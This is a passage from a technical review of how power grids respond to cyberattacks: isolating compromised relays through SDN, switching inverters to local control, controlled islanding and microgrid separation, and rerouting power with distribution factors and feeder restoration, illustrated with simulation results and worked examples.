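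Blocking a relay's ability to trip is a much more serious step. *Cyber System Recovery for IEC 61850 Substations*, by Zhu, Hong and colleagues, includes it as one of two ways to begin isolation in a substation. Detection software that finds an attack can tell all the substation's relays to block their protection and control functions, so that the attacker can't use them to open breakers. Alternatively, an operator receives the alarm and starts the isolation manually. While the functions are blocked, the relays can't clear a real short circuit either, so blocking them is a poor choice for anything longer than a brief pause.

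A system can also reverse a command after it takes effect. In the first of two tests by Vaagensmith and colleagues, the attacker sent a single command to open a breaker in a simulated microgrid. The operator's control station had a standing instruction to keep that breaker closed, so it sent a command to close it again. The network response software waited to see whether the breaker would close, then took no action. Even this brief opening unexpectedly caused the voltage to fall to zero as well at a bus upstream of the breaker that should still have had power from the generator.

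### Switching to local control

If a device's instructions come from a source that may be compromised, the device can ignore them and follow a simple rule of its own. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (Rafy, Patari and Srivastava, 2026) develops this approach for the controllers of solar inverters and similar equipment on a distribution feeder. In holonic control, each controller can work alone or as a member of a group. These controllers regulate voltage by making the inverters supply or absorb reactive power.

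Every controller calculates two scores. For the anomaly score, a small neural network trained on normal operation tries to reproduce the latest voltage and reactive-power values, and a large error means that the values are unusual. The impact score measures how far the voltages at neighbouring controllers have moved, giving most weight to the neighbours whose voltages affect this one most strongly. What happens next depends on the scores:

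- If the anomaly score is above its limit, the controller switches to local control. It leaves reactive power at zero while the voltage is near its target, supplies some when the voltage is low and absorbs some when it is high.
- If the impact score is high and the neighbours are closely linked electrically, the controllers form a temporary zone and choose a leader.
- If the impact score is high and the controller can't keep voltages within limits, or has little reactive power to spare, it moves to central coordination.

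A high anomaly score is enough to switch an inverter to local control, even without confirmation from its neighbours. This fits the threshold rule, since the switch affects only one inverter and does little harm if the alarm is false. A timer prevents controllers from switching back and forth, and each controller gradually blends its old command into the new one to avoid a jump in voltage.

Rafy and colleagues tested the system on a simulated feeder with Raspberry Pi computers as the controllers. When they falsified the voltage readings at Node 118, its anomaly score rose sharply while its impact score stayed low. Only the controller at that node switched to local control, and its neighbour carried on as before. The voltage at Node 118 remained within bounds and behaved better than in a run without the switch. The study does not report a response time in seconds.

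Local control protects better against false instructions than against false measurements. The local rule still uses the inverter's own voltage reading, so the inverter keeps responding to that reading if it stays false. The inverter's reactive power limits then restrict the harm.

### Isolating a host through software-defined networking

The next step is to block all of a device's messages. In software-defined networking (SDN), a central controller sets the rules network switches use to forward messages and can change them at any time. To isolate a host, meaning any computer or device on the network, the controller changes the rules so that the switches drop that host's traffic.

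Zhu and colleagues tested this on an emulated substation network. In one scenario, a compromised relay sent forged trip messages. The detection software took the sender's address from the messages, and the SDN controller set the switch to drop everything from that address. In the other, a remote user sent malicious commands through the firewall. The controller blocked that user's address and then all incoming traffic through the firewall until recovery was complete. Test messages confirmed that neither the relay nor the remote user could still reach the rest of the network.

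An attacker can get around an address block by using a new address. Zhu and colleagues reply that the controller will block each new address as soon as the software detects a malicious message from it. By then at least one message has got through, and one trip message may be enough to open a breaker. If the attacker copies a healthy relay's address, the system may cut off the wrong device. Girdhar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *SDN-Based Smart Cyber Switching (SCS) for Cyber Restoration of a Digital Substation*, instead disable the network port that the compromised relay is plugged into, which works whatever address the attacker uses.

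If the software doesn't know where the attacker is, it can search by trial and error. In their second test, Vaagensmith and colleagues used a simulated 13-bus microgrid, connected to the control station by three SDN switches that were each linked to the other two. The attacker repeatedly opened and closed the same breaker while flooding the control station's network with traffic, so that the station couldn't send a command to close it. When the intrusion detector recognised the attack, the SDN controller disabled one link. If the attack continued, the controller restored that link and disabled another, and after trying each link separately it disabled them in pairs. This eventually cut off the attacker's switch, and the control station regained contact and closed the breaker. The attack lasted 7.7 seconds.

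The 7.7 seconds is fast compared with a person, but the researchers had given the detector a custom signature, or recognisable pattern, for exactly this attack, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly it would notice an unfamiliar one. The test network also had only three links, which gives six single links and pairs to try. A network with 30 links would have 465, and every wrong guess interrupts legitimate traffic. The test did not use the proposed response matrix, which the researchers left for future work.

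Engineers can also divide a grid's cyber network into segments before an attack. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart) calculates where to place the divisions, assuming an attacker who knows the whole grid but can break into only a limited number of segments. The best divisions reduced the power lost in the worst possible attack by 31% on a model grid with 9 buses and by 56% on one with 30.

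### Handing over the device's functions

An isolated relay no longer does its job, so another device has to take over. Zhu and colleagues keep a standby device running in the substation with a file containing every relay's configuration. When the SDN controller isolates a relay, it redirects the relay's incoming messages to the standby device, which loads the matching configuration and performs the relay's main functions. Once staff have removed the attacker and restored the relay, the standby device returns to waiting.

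Girdhar and colleagues use a software relay that runs continuously. They tested it with physical relays and a real-time grid simulator. In one attack, false current and voltage data compromised an overcurrent relay, which trips when current is too high. In another, forged trip messages compromised a differential relay, which compares the current entering and leaving a piece of equipment. In both cases, the system disabled the affected relay's port and the software relay took over. If the false data comes from another device, though, that device stays connected after the relay's port is disabled, and the software relay may receive the same false data.

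Computers can also check one another continuously. Cai and Phan (2025) designed a system called GEOSHIELD for railways and power grids. To withstand one compromised computer, it runs two copies of each control task on different computers. If the results differ, other computers repeat the calculation, identify the computer that gave the wrong answer, and move its tasks elsewhere. The system has to finish within the time that the physical process can tolerate, which Cai and Phan give as 2 seconds for under-frequency load shedding.

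Compromised computers are harder to detect when sites are far apart, because a message may be late due to a compromised sender or a slow network. Cai and Phan measured pairs of messages sent in quick succession between the same two sites and found that they nearly always arrived within about 5 milliseconds of each other. If one arrives much later than its companion, the system treats the delay as possibly deliberate, and it temporarily excludes a computer that sends such late messages too often. Without this check, an attacker could hold back messages to force part of the grid into a restricted safe mode. The method assumes that only a limited number of computers are compromised and that the sensors are honest, so it does not protect against consistent false data.

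All four studies of isolation or local control took place on test beds with simulated grids:

| Study | Test system | Attack | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaagensmith and colleagues | Simulated 13-bus microgrid, emulated SDN | Repeated breaker commands and flooding of the control station's network | 7.7 seconds | Attacker cut off, breaker closed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Emulated substation network with a grid simulator | Forged trip messages; malicious remote commands | Not reported | Sender blocked; standby device took over from the relay |
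| Girdhar and colleagues | Two physical relays with a grid simulator | False measurements; forged trip messages | Not reported | Relay's port disabled, software relay took over |
| Rafy and colleagues | Simulated feeder with Raspberry Pi controllers | False voltage readings at one node | Not reported in seconds | Only the attacked node switched to local control |

### What the operator loses

When a device is isolated, the control room loses its readings, which also helped to check readings from other devices. In the three-meter example, removing one meter leaves enough readings to calculate the flows, but none to check them against. Removing a second makes the calculation impossible. El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026), in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, warn that parts of a grid can become unobservable in this way even after operators have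 detected an attack. An attacker could then physically damage equipment there, and operators would see the effects only once they reached the part of the grid that is still observable, which might be too late to prevent a wider outage.

The operator also loses remote control of a device that is cut off. Vaagensmith and colleagues point out that a firewall rule that blocks an attack can also cut off a controller from the equipment it controls, with dangerous physical effects.

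Whether protection is lost as well depends on how the substation is built. In many older substations, wires carry the measurements to the relay and the trip signal to the breaker, so a relay without a network connection can still clear a fault on its own line. In a digital substation like the one Girdhar and colleagues reproduced, both travel over the network, so disabling the relay's port leaves it unable to measure the current or trip the breaker. Girdhar and colleagues describe the handover to the software relay as seamless, but they don't report how long it takes. If a fault occurred during even a one-second gap, backup relays further away would have to clear it, usually more slowly and with more customers losing power.

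## How is a grid split into islands that can run alone?

Isolating a compromised relay doesn't bring back the lines and generators that an attacker has tripped. Their loss shifts power onto neighbouring lines, and if some of those overload and trip too, the outage can spread far beyond the equipment the attacker reached. Controlled islanding is meant to stop such a cascade by deliberately splitting the grid into parts that each balance their own generation and load.

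System operators worldwide split a grid only as a last resort, according to *Cascading-Driven Intentional Controlled Islanding for Enhancing Power Grid Operational Resilience* (2025). The same paper, which is mainly about extreme weather, argues that operating standards for when and where to split take too little account of large disturbances. Research on splitting a grid in the presence of an attacker is fairly recent. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries* (2021) found very little earlier work on it.

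### When to split

Splitting the grid too early cuts power to some customers whom a milder action could have kept supplied. If operators wait too long, the generators fall out of step and the grid breaks up in unplanned places. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, call the moment to act the "point of no return", beyond which only islanding can prevent a collapse.

Their survey covers several ways to recognise when to split the grid. One uses a decision tree to identify grid conditions that warrant a split. Another calculates a risk index for each possible boundary from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which take precisely timed voltage and current readings many times a second. A simpler method uses relays at the generators to detect locally when a machine is falling out of step with the rest of the grid. It needs no long-distance communication, so it could still work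 while an attacker is blocking or falsifying the PMU data, provided the relays are intact.

A cyber alarm can arrive before any of these methods detects a problem. Splitting the grid on the alarm alone would protect it earliest, but every false alarm could then leave some customers without power.

### Which generators belong together

The generators in an island must stay synchronized after the split, so engineers look for coherent groups, meaning generators whose rotors swing together after a disturbance. Strong electrical connections usually hold a group together, while weaker lines between groups let the groups swing slowly against each other.

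The standard method, slow coherency, finds these groups from a simplified model of the rotors:

Δδ″ = A Δδ, with A = M⁻¹K

Here Δδ lists how far each rotor's angle has moved from its normal value, and Δδ″ is the acceleration of those angles. M contains the generators' inertias, and K contains the strength of the electrical coupling between them. Each eigenvector of A describes one pattern in which the rotors can swing. Generators with similar entries in the eigenvectors for the slowest patterns move together, so they go in the same group.

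The model leaves out damping and assumes constant mechanical power. It also keeps the generator groups fixed, although a real disturbance can change which generators swing together. Newer methods instead identify the groups from PMU readings during the event, so the split depends on measurements that an attacker may have altered.

### The optimisation problem

Once the groups are known, a program can search for the best boundary. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if the line between buses i and j stays closed and 0 if it opens, and let xᵢₖ be 1 if bus i belongs to island k. Dᵢ is the demand at bus i before the split, dᵢ the load it still receives afterwards, and gᵢ its generation. The power flowing from i to j is pᵢⱼ. The usual goal is to disconnect as little load as possible:

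minimise Σ (Dᵢ − dᵢ)

The solution has to satisfy these constraints:

- **Membership.** Every bus belongs to exactly one island, so Σₖ xᵢₖ = 1. A line can stay closed only if both its ends are in the same island, so zᵢⱼ ≤ Σₖ xᵢₖxⱼₖ.
- **Coherency.** For every generator bus i in coherent group k, xᵢₖ = 1.
- **Connectivity.** Closed lines must link all the buses in an island. The program can check this with an imaginary flow: one bus in each island sends a unit to every other bus there, using only closed lines.
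- **Balance.** At every bus, gᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ. Generation must also stay within each machine's limits.
- **Line limits.** If Pᵢⱼ is the line's rating, then −Pᵢⱼzᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢⱼ ≤ Pᵢⱼzᵢⱼ. This also sets the flow on an open line to zero.
- **Voltage.** The voltage at every bus must stay between its lower and upper limits.

The flows must also obey the laws of electricity. A common simplification, DC power flow, sets pᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ) on each closed line, where θ is the voltage angle and bᵢⱼ depends on the line. An open line doesn't have to satisfy this equation, so the program writes it as

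−M(1 − zᵢⱼ) ≤ bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ) − pᵢⱼ ≤ M(1 − zᵢⱼ)

where M is now a very large number. If the line is closed, both outer terms are zero and the equation holds exactly. If it is open, the limits are so wide that they have no effect.

Despite its name, DC power flow approximates an alternating-current grid. It treats voltage magnitudes as fixed and, as *New Cycle-based Formulation, Cost Function, and Heuristics for DC OPF* (2023) notes, leaves out reactive power. It therefore can't enforce the voltage constraint. *Optimization-based Islanding of Power Networks using Piecewise Linear AC Power Flow* (2013) reports that an earlier DC-based method produced islands with voltages outside their limits. A closer approximation of the alternating-current equations avoided this. On the IEEE 39-bus system, a widely used test grid with ten generators, one of its optimised solutions formed two islands but still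 disconnected 297 MW of load in one and 14 MW in the other, together about 5% of demand.

Han and colleagues used the DC version on the same test grid. They simulated a short circuit that lasted 0.4 seconds and made the generators lose synchronism. Half a second after the fault cleared, they opened five lines to form three islands, and the generators in each island regained synchronism. The list of lines to open was already available at that point in the simulation. A control room would have to calculate the list during the event or prepare it in advance, and an operator could not approve it in half a second.

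The calculation can take too long. The 39-bus grid has 46 lines and transformers, which gives 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, combinations of open and closed. Solvers rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (Cheng and Clark, 2026) points out that this type of calculation can become computationally demanding as the network grows.

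### The graph-partitioning shortcut

A faster approach treats the grid as a graph, with buses as points and lines as the links between them. Each link gets a weight equal to the power it carries. The program then looks for a boundary that separates the generator groups while cutting as little flow as possible:

minimise Σ (1 − zᵢⱼ)|pᵢⱼ|

where pᵢⱼ is the flow before the split. Spectral clustering, a common way to do this, calculates eigenvectors of a matrix of the weights and uses their entries as coordinates for the buses. Buses that lie close together in these coordinates go in the same island.

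Choosing boundaries that cut little power flow makes sense because an island's shortfall can't be larger than the total flow cut at its boundary, but it can be much smaller. If one line brings 50 MW into an area and another takes 50 MW out, cutting both interrupts 100 MW of flow but leaves the area balanced. Minimizing the flow cut would instead select a boundary with a single 40 MW import, which leaves a shortfall of 40 MW.

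The method also reveals little about what happens after the split. In *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020), generator coherency is the only constraint, so the program doesn't check whether the remaining lines can carry the new flows or whether voltages stay within limits. *Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid* (2017) criticises several earlier partitioning methods for ignoring load shedding and line limits. Some graph methods leave out coherency too, and Han and colleagues warn that generators in the resulting islands may not stay in step. A utility could use the shortcut to find candidate boundaries quickly, then run a fuller simulation on each if it has time.

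### How fast does an unbalanced island fail?

For example, an island has 500 MW of load and 420 MW of generation. Before the split, it imported the remaining 80 MW over two tie lines, 50 MW on one and 30 MW on the other. Opening both lines leaves the island 80 MW short, and for the first moments the energy stored in its rotating machines covers the shortfall.

The inertia constant H gives the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply a machine's full rated power. Suppose the island has synchronous machines rated at S = 600 MVA in total (megavolt-amperes, the unit for machine ratings), with H = 4 seconds. They store 600 × 4 = 2,400 megawatt-seconds. Stored energy depends on the square of the speed, which puts a factor of 2 in the formula for the initial change in frequency:

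df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2HS) = 50 × (−80)/(2 × 4 × 600) ≈ −0.83 Hz per second

f₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, and ΔP is generation minus load. At this rate, the frequency drops from 50 to 49 Hz in 1.2 seconds. Governors and load shedding then change the rate, so the formula describes only the start of the fall.

| Situation at the split | Shortfall | Synchronous capacity | Initial fall per second | Time to fall 1 Hz at that rate |
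|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 MW | 600 MVA | 0.83 Hz | 1.2 s |
| Inverters without imitated inertia replace half the machines | 80 MW | 300 MVA | 1.67 Hz | 0.6 s |
| Software disconnects 60 MW of load as the island forms | 20 MW | 600 MVA | 0.21 Hz | 4.8 s |
| Software disconnects 80 MW of load as the island forms | 0 MW | 600 MVA | 0 Hz | No fall |

SCADA readings arrive only every few seconds, so the frequency could fall by 1 Hz before the operator's screen shows any change. Nobody can approve under-frequency load shedding in that time, so relays set to start it at 49 Hz will act without approval.

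An operator can still approve the whole plan before the first breaker opens, including which 80 MW of load the software will disconnect when the island forms. With more time, those customers might keep their power. If the island's generators have 80 MW of spare capacity, the operator can raise their output until the tie lines carry almost nothing, then open the lines. Raising output can take minutes, so this requires a warning well before the grid becomes unstable.

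### Splitting a simulated grid during a cyberattack

Hashemi, Panteli and colleagues (2024), at the University of Cyprus and Delft University of Technology, combined attack detection with islanding in *Operational Mitigation of Cyberattack-Induced Cascading Failures in Power Systems*. They simulated attackers who forged trip commands to relays and replayed old measurements to hide what was happening. Their system splits the grid only if it detects an attack and a physical limit, such as a line's rating, has been exceeded, so a false cyber alarm alone would not cause a split.

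The detector compares PMU readings from neighbouring buses. A real disturbance changes them all in similar ways, so a bus whose voltage stops changing in step with its neighbours' voltages may be sending replayed data. If a line trips but the measurements show no sign of a fault, the trip command may be forged. In 100 test cases, the detector caught nine of the ten attacks and wrongly flagged two of the 90 cases without an attack.

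The program then groups the coherent generators and uses spectral clustering to find a boundary around the affected equipment that minimises the power flow cut. The researchers measured the outcome separately as demand not served, which is the load left without power once the grid has settled.

The calculation used a cascade model that simulates voltages and frequencies over time. The model includes governors, overcurrent relays, load shedding and the relays that trip generators when frequency is too high or too low. The test system was the IEEE 39-bus grid with a demand of about 6,260 MW.

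In one case, the attackers tripped a generator and two lines at 2 seconds. The software took about 5 seconds to calculate a response, then opened four lines at 7 seconds to form three islands. Without islanding, the cascade took out three generators, 14 buses and 21 lines or transformers.

| Attack | Demand lost without islanding | Demand lost with islanding | Saving as a share of total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
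| Forged trips of a line and a transformer | 1,382 MW (22.1%) | 1,183 MW (18.9%) | 3.2% |
| Forged trips of a generator and two lines | 3,264 MW (52.2%) | 1,111 MW (17.8%) | 34.4% |
| Forged trips of two lines, replayed measurements at two buses | 4,751 MW (76%) | 1,816 MW (29%) | 47% |

The paper's headline figure of 47% is a share of total demand. Islanding avoided about 62% of the loss in that case, but only 14% in the mildest case.

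Using these savings as L gives a rough estimate of the threshold in the previous section's rule, act if p > C/(C + L). Suppose an unnecessary split loses 311 MW, as in the optimised split of the same test grid described above. For the attack that tripped a generator and two lines, islanding saves 2,153 MW, so it is worthwhile if the probability of such an attack is above about 13%. For the mildest attack, it saves only 199 MW, and the threshold rises to about 61%. The software would therefore have to predict how far the cascade will spread, as well as whether there is an attack.

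The graph shortcut did not check line limits during clustering. As a result, a line inside one of the three islands overloaded after they formed, and its relay tripped it at 29 seconds. The islands survived, but the same omission could be more serious on a grid with less spare capacity.

An operator might have had 20 or 30 seconds to approve the split. In the run without islanding, low or high frequency tripped two generators at 66.7 and 81.7 seconds, more than a minute after the attack. But the researchers tested only an immediate split, and lines that overload during the delay could make the calculated boundary useless.

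All of this assumes that the defenders can control the breakers on the boundary. The simulated attackers hit two to four targets, including at most one generator, and did not interfere with the split itself. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers locked operators out of the system they would have used to send commands to the breakers.

In *Cyber-physical-aware cascading mitigation in converter-dominated power systems*, Hashemi, Rajkumar and colleagues (2025) prepared the grid before an attack by replacing some alternating-current lines with high-voltage direct-current links, which can carry power between areas that are not synchronized. In simulation, combining these links with controlled islanding increased served demand by up to 88% on the 39-bus grid and 97% on a 118-bus grid. A utility can't add such links in an emergency, so they are a long-term investment that makes later splits easier.

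### Does the order of switching matter?

In the 80 MW example, opening either tie line leaves the other carrying the full 80 MW. If one line is rated at 60 MW and the other at 100 MW, the operator should open the 60 MW line first. Opening the 100 MW line first would overload the 60 MW line, which might trip before the operator had finished preparing the island. The island's frequency starts to fall only when the last line opens, because until then the island is still part of the larger grid.

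*Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (2019) considers splitting a grid in advance, when operators have warning of a threat but don't know exactly what form it will take, as with many early cyber alarms. It uses a form of spectral clustering to find small islands that can sustain themselves. On a large grid, choosing the order of the steps is also a substantial problem. A Virginia Tech dissertation on the same kind of advance split, *Power Grid Partitioning and Monitoring Methods for Improving Resilience*, develops rules of thumb for choosing a sequence that keeps the grid within its limits at every step.

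Han and colleagues showed in a small simulation how much the order of switching can matter. They changed the layout of a nine-bus grid, without splitting it, by closing two lines and opening two others. They scored each sequence by how much it disturbed the grid (lower is better). Among sequences that kept the grid within its operating limits, the worst scored 10.6 and the best 1.11. Adjusting generators and voltage equipment between steps reduced the score to 0.55.

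The smoothest sequence took about 50 seconds because the grid had to settle after each step. That delay is acceptable when splitting the grid in advance or reconnecting islands later. If generators are already falling out of step, the breakers have to open at almost the same time, and the software can reduce the disturbance only by choosing a better boundary.

### How a microgrid separates and runs alone

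A microgrid avoids much of this difficulty because engineers have chosen its boundary in advance. It usually connects to the main grid at one place, the point of common coupling, where a breaker can separate it. Keeping the voltage and frequency steady afterwards is harder.

While a microgrid is connected, the main grid sets its voltage and frequency. Once the breaker opens, at least one source in the microgrid has to set them. Most solar plants and batteries use grid-following inverters, which measure the existing voltage and feed in current to match, so they need another source to follow. That source can be a synchronous generator with a governor or a grid-forming inverter, which produces its own voltage waveform. If a battery's inverter can work in either mode, the microgrid controller switches it to grid-forming at separation.

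An isolated network may keep running briefly even when no one planned for it to. *Quantifying the Unintentional Islanding Risk* (2026) describes how local generation can keep a disconnected network live while controls interact and disturb its voltage and frequency. A crew could mistake the live line for a dead one. Inverters therefore normally include protection that shuts them down when they detect an unplanned island, and a microgrid needs settings that recognise a planned one.

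Grid-forming sources can share changes in load through droop control, which lowers a source's frequency as its power output rises. In the steady state, the rules that Han and colleagues use become

ω = ωˢ + kₚ(pˢ − p)

v = vˢ + k_q(qˢ − q)

where ω is the frequency, v the voltage, p the real power and q the reactive power. The superscript s marks the planned value, and the constants kₚ and k_q set how strongly frequency and voltage respond.

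Suppose two identical inverters each lower their frequency by 0.2 Hz for every extra megawatt they supply. If the load rises by 1 MW, each supplies another 0.5 MW and the frequency settles 0.1 Hz lower. They share the increase without exchanging messages because both measure the same frequency, so droop control can continue after a defender cuts the microgrid's communication links.

The frequency stays 0.1 Hz too low until a slower layer of control corrects it. That layer often does use communication, and it has to know which sources are still connected to one another. *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) tested such a layer on a simulated group of microgrids. When the researchers cut both the power line and the communication link to one microgrid, the frequency and voltage deviated only slightly. In another test they cut only the power connection,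 and the controllers exchanged information that no longer matched the electrical network, which the paper compares to false data injection. An automated response system should therefore update the communication links and the list of connected sources whenever it opens a power breaker.

### Joining the islands again

Before the breaker at the point of common coupling closes, the voltages on its two sides must have nearly the same size, frequency and phase angle. The voltage across the open breaker is about 17% of normal when the two sides are 10 degrees apart, and twice normal when they are 180 degrees apart. Closing the breaker at 180 degrees can cause a very large current and damage generator shafts.

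Before reconnection, the microgrid controller adjusts its sources until the two sides of the breaker almost match. A small difference in frequency makes the phase angle between them change steadily. With a difference of 0.1 Hz, the angle goes through a full circle every 10 seconds and stays within 10 degrees of a match for just under 0.6 seconds. An operator can approve the reconnection, but equipment at the breaker has to time it. A local relay should also block any command to close the breaker at the wrong moment, because an attacker with access to the breaker could otherwise use reconnection to damage equipment.

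Large islands that are stable apart may become unstable when reconnected. Cheng and Clark therefore choose the split and the later reconnection in one calculation. Once the stable islands have settled, their method reconnects a line between them only if the combined network meets a mathematical condition for stability. The unstable islands stay separate. They tested the method on simplified linear networks, so it still needs testing on a detailed model of a power grid.

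### Does islanding protect against an attacker?

Islanding can stop a cascade from spreading and let a healthy area keep supplying its customers, but it doesn't remove an attacker. Opening a tie line leaves the communication network unchanged, so an intruder who could reach a generator's controller before the split can usually still reach it afterwards. Blocking outside connections as well would not stop malware programmed in advance, such as the malware linked to the 2016 attack in Ukraine.

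An attacker inside the island may do more damage than on a larger grid. In the island with 600 MVA of synchronous machines, tripping a 50 MW generator that contributes little inertia makes the frequency fall at about 0.52 Hz per second. On a grid with 100 times the synchronous capacity and the same inertia constant, it would fall at about 0.005 Hz per second. The island also has fewer other generators to replace the lost power.

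The microgrid controller is an especially valuable target because it can open the main breaker, change the inverters' settings and disconnect customers. An attacker who controls it can make the microgrid separate and then run it badly, without attacking the main grid. *Impact Assessment of Cyberattacks in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2025) simulates switching attacks that force a microgrid to separate, so separation may be what the attacker wants.

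A defender can try to keep the compromised equipment in as small an island as possible, but customers in that island still depend on the equipment. *Event-Triggered Islanding in Inverter-Based Grids* (2023) splits a simulated 24-bus grid in two steps. After detecting malicious behaviour at one bus, the software split the grid into two islands that could both supply their load, which raised operating costs by 0.05%. When the problem at that bus continued, the software split the grid further and had to disconnect some customers. Splitting in steps limits the harm from the first decision, but a patient attacker could stop after the first split and wait for the grid to reconnect.

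The later journal version, *Event Triggered Islanding in Inverter Based Grids* (2025), reports 100% accuracy and detection within 22 milliseconds. These are simulation results, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for a working grid.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) let a learned system decide when each of four simulated microgrids should separate. Its training rewards correct detection and penalises false alarms, separation and unserved load. In the simulation, whenever no attack was under way, a new one had a 45% chance of starting in each time step. If attacks lasted four steps on average, one would be under way about 77% of the time, so even a system that separated at random would usually do so during an attack. The simulation therefore gives little idea of how often the system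 would separate needlessly on a real grid, where attacks are rare.

Islanding offers much better protection if the attacker is outside the island and has no way in. To keep the attacker out, the defender has to cut the communication links at the same boundary as the power lines. The island then needs local controls that work without the main control room. Droop control provides part of this local control, as long as nobody has tampered with its settings.

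Staff need to check an island's controllers for malicious software before they close the tie lines to reconnect it. Cheng and Clark call an island stable if its physical state settles after the split, but a stable island can still have dormant malicious software in one of its controllers.

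## How is power rerouted around a part that has been isolated?

A defender can often isolate one line or substation and keep the rest of the grid connected, but the power that flowed through the isolated part must then reach customers another way. On the transmission network, power shifts to the remaining lines immediately, without any command, and the difficulty is keeping those lines from overloading. On a distribution feeder, customers beyond the isolated section have no power until a switch connects them to another source.

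### Where the power goes when a line opens

Power divides among the available lines according to their impedance, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. They can only change the flows by opening or closing switches, changing generation, disconnecting load, or adjusting the few special devices that steer power, such as phase-shifting transformers.

To predict what happens when line k opens, engineers use the formula

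fₗ′ = fₗ + LODFₗₖ · fₖ

where fₖ is the flow on line k before it opens, and fₗ and fₗ′ are the flows on another line l before and after. LODFₗₖ, the line outage distribution factor, is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l.

*A Dual Method for Computing Power Transfer Distribution Factors* (2015) explains how to calculate this factor without removing the line from the model. The method adds an imaginary supply ΔP at one end of line k and an equal demand at the other. If ΔP equals the whole flow on line k, the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were gone. Let PTDFₗₖ be the share of a transfer between the ends of line k that flows over line l. The condition is then fₖ + PTDFₖₖΔP = ΔP, which gives

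LODFₗₖ = PTDFₗₖ / (1 − PTDFₖₖ)

Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 100 MW and have a limit of 140 MW. Each line takes a third of any transfer, so if one opens, each remaining line picks up (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2 of the lost flow and carries 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 MW. The two remaining lines can carry only 280 MW together, so the transfer has to fall from 300 MW to 280 MW.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line if 300 MW still crosses | Largest transfer within limits | Largest transfer that could survive losing one more line |
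|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 MW | 420 MW | 280 MW |
| 2 | 150 MW | 280 MW | 140 MW |
| 1 | 300 MW | 140 MW | 0 MW |

The 20 MW cut removes the overload but leaves no margin. To satisfy the N-1 criterion, the operator has to reduce the transfer to 140 MW. Following the criterion before the attack would have limited the transfer to 280 MW, unless the lines could safely carry more for a short time.

*Interface Networks for Failure Localization in Power Systems* (2022) points out that when a line in a meshed grid is disconnected, flows on the remaining lines can rise, fall or even reverse. Line outage distribution factors give the change on each remaining line as a fraction of the flow the lost line was carrying. They depend on the grid's layout and impedances but not on how much power it is carrying, so a control room can calculate them in advance. They are approximate because they come from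 the simplified DC power-flow model. The formula for them also fails if the lost line was the only link between two parts of the grid. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) shows that its denominator is then zero, which corresponds to the grid splitting in two.

When an attacker opens several lines together, the single-line effects don't add up to the combined effect. If two of the three lines open, adding the effects gives 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 MW on the last one, but it has to carry all 300 MW. A program that calculates only single outages would therefore badly underestimate the overload. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) derives a separate expression for double outages.

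### Redispatch and transmission switching

To reduce the transfer by 20 MW, the operator lowers generation on the sending side by 20 MW and raises it on the receiving side by the same amount, which is called redispatch. If the receiving side has no spare generation, the operator has to cut off 20 MW of customer demand there instead.

Redispatch can require shifting much more generation than the size of the overload. In the example, each line carries half of the transfer, so relieving the overloaded line by 10 MW takes a 20 MW shift. If only a tenth of a shift between two generators passed over that line, the same relief would take a 100 MW shift.

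Opening another line, which is called transmission switching, sometimes relieves an overload better than redispatch does. Suppose two parallel paths carry 200 and 100 MW and have limits of 320 and 80 MW, so the second is overloaded. Redispatch would have to cut the total from 300 to 240 MW to bring the second path down to 80 MW. If the operator opens that path instead, all 300 MW moves to the first, which can carry it, and no generation has to change. However, the receiving area then depends on a single path. During an attack, that may be worse than a 60 MW reduction, since one more malicious command could cut the connection completely.

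The defender may have to reroute messages as well as power. *Cooperative Optimization of Grid-Edge Cyber and Physical Resources* (2025) plans both together on a simulated 14-bus grid. After isolating the communication node at a generator bus, the program chose a neighbouring node to reroute messages through. The simulation scheduled power a day ahead in two-hour steps, so it gives little evidence about rerouting within seconds or minutes.

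### How a feeder restores its customers

Automatic feeder switching, or fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), relies on normally open tie switches, which can connect the end of one feeder to another. Suppose feeder A supplies four sections in a row, each with 2 MW of load, and a short circuit occurs in section 2. A tie switch can connect the far end of section 4 to feeder B, which is carrying 7 MW of its 10 MW capacity.

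1. The breaker at the substation trips, and all four sections lose power. Sensors along the line report where fault current flowed, which places the fault in section 2.
2. The software opens the switches on both sides of section 2, then closes the substation breaker again. Section 1 has power.
3. The software checks whether feeder B can supply sections 3 and 4. They need 4 MW, but feeder B has only 3 MW to spare.
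4. The software can open the switch between sections 3 and 4 and restore section 4 alone. Alternatively, it can first move at least 1 MW of feeder B's load to a third feeder, which makes room for both sections.
5. The software closes the tie switch. Section 2 waits for the repair crew.

The capacity check uses the loads from before the fault because sections 3 and 4 draw no power during the outage. Demand can exceed those loads after a long outage, when many heaters and refrigerators start together.

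The feeder also has to stay radial, meaning that each section receives power from only one direction. If switches closed a loop, fault current could arrive from both ends, which the relays on a simple feeder are not set up to handle. A radial network with one source has one fewer closed branch than it has buses. *Uncertainty aware resilience enhancement of energy hub integrated distribution networks* simulates a 33-bus feeder and always keeps 32 branches energised, so the program has to open another branch to close a tie.

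### The restoration problem

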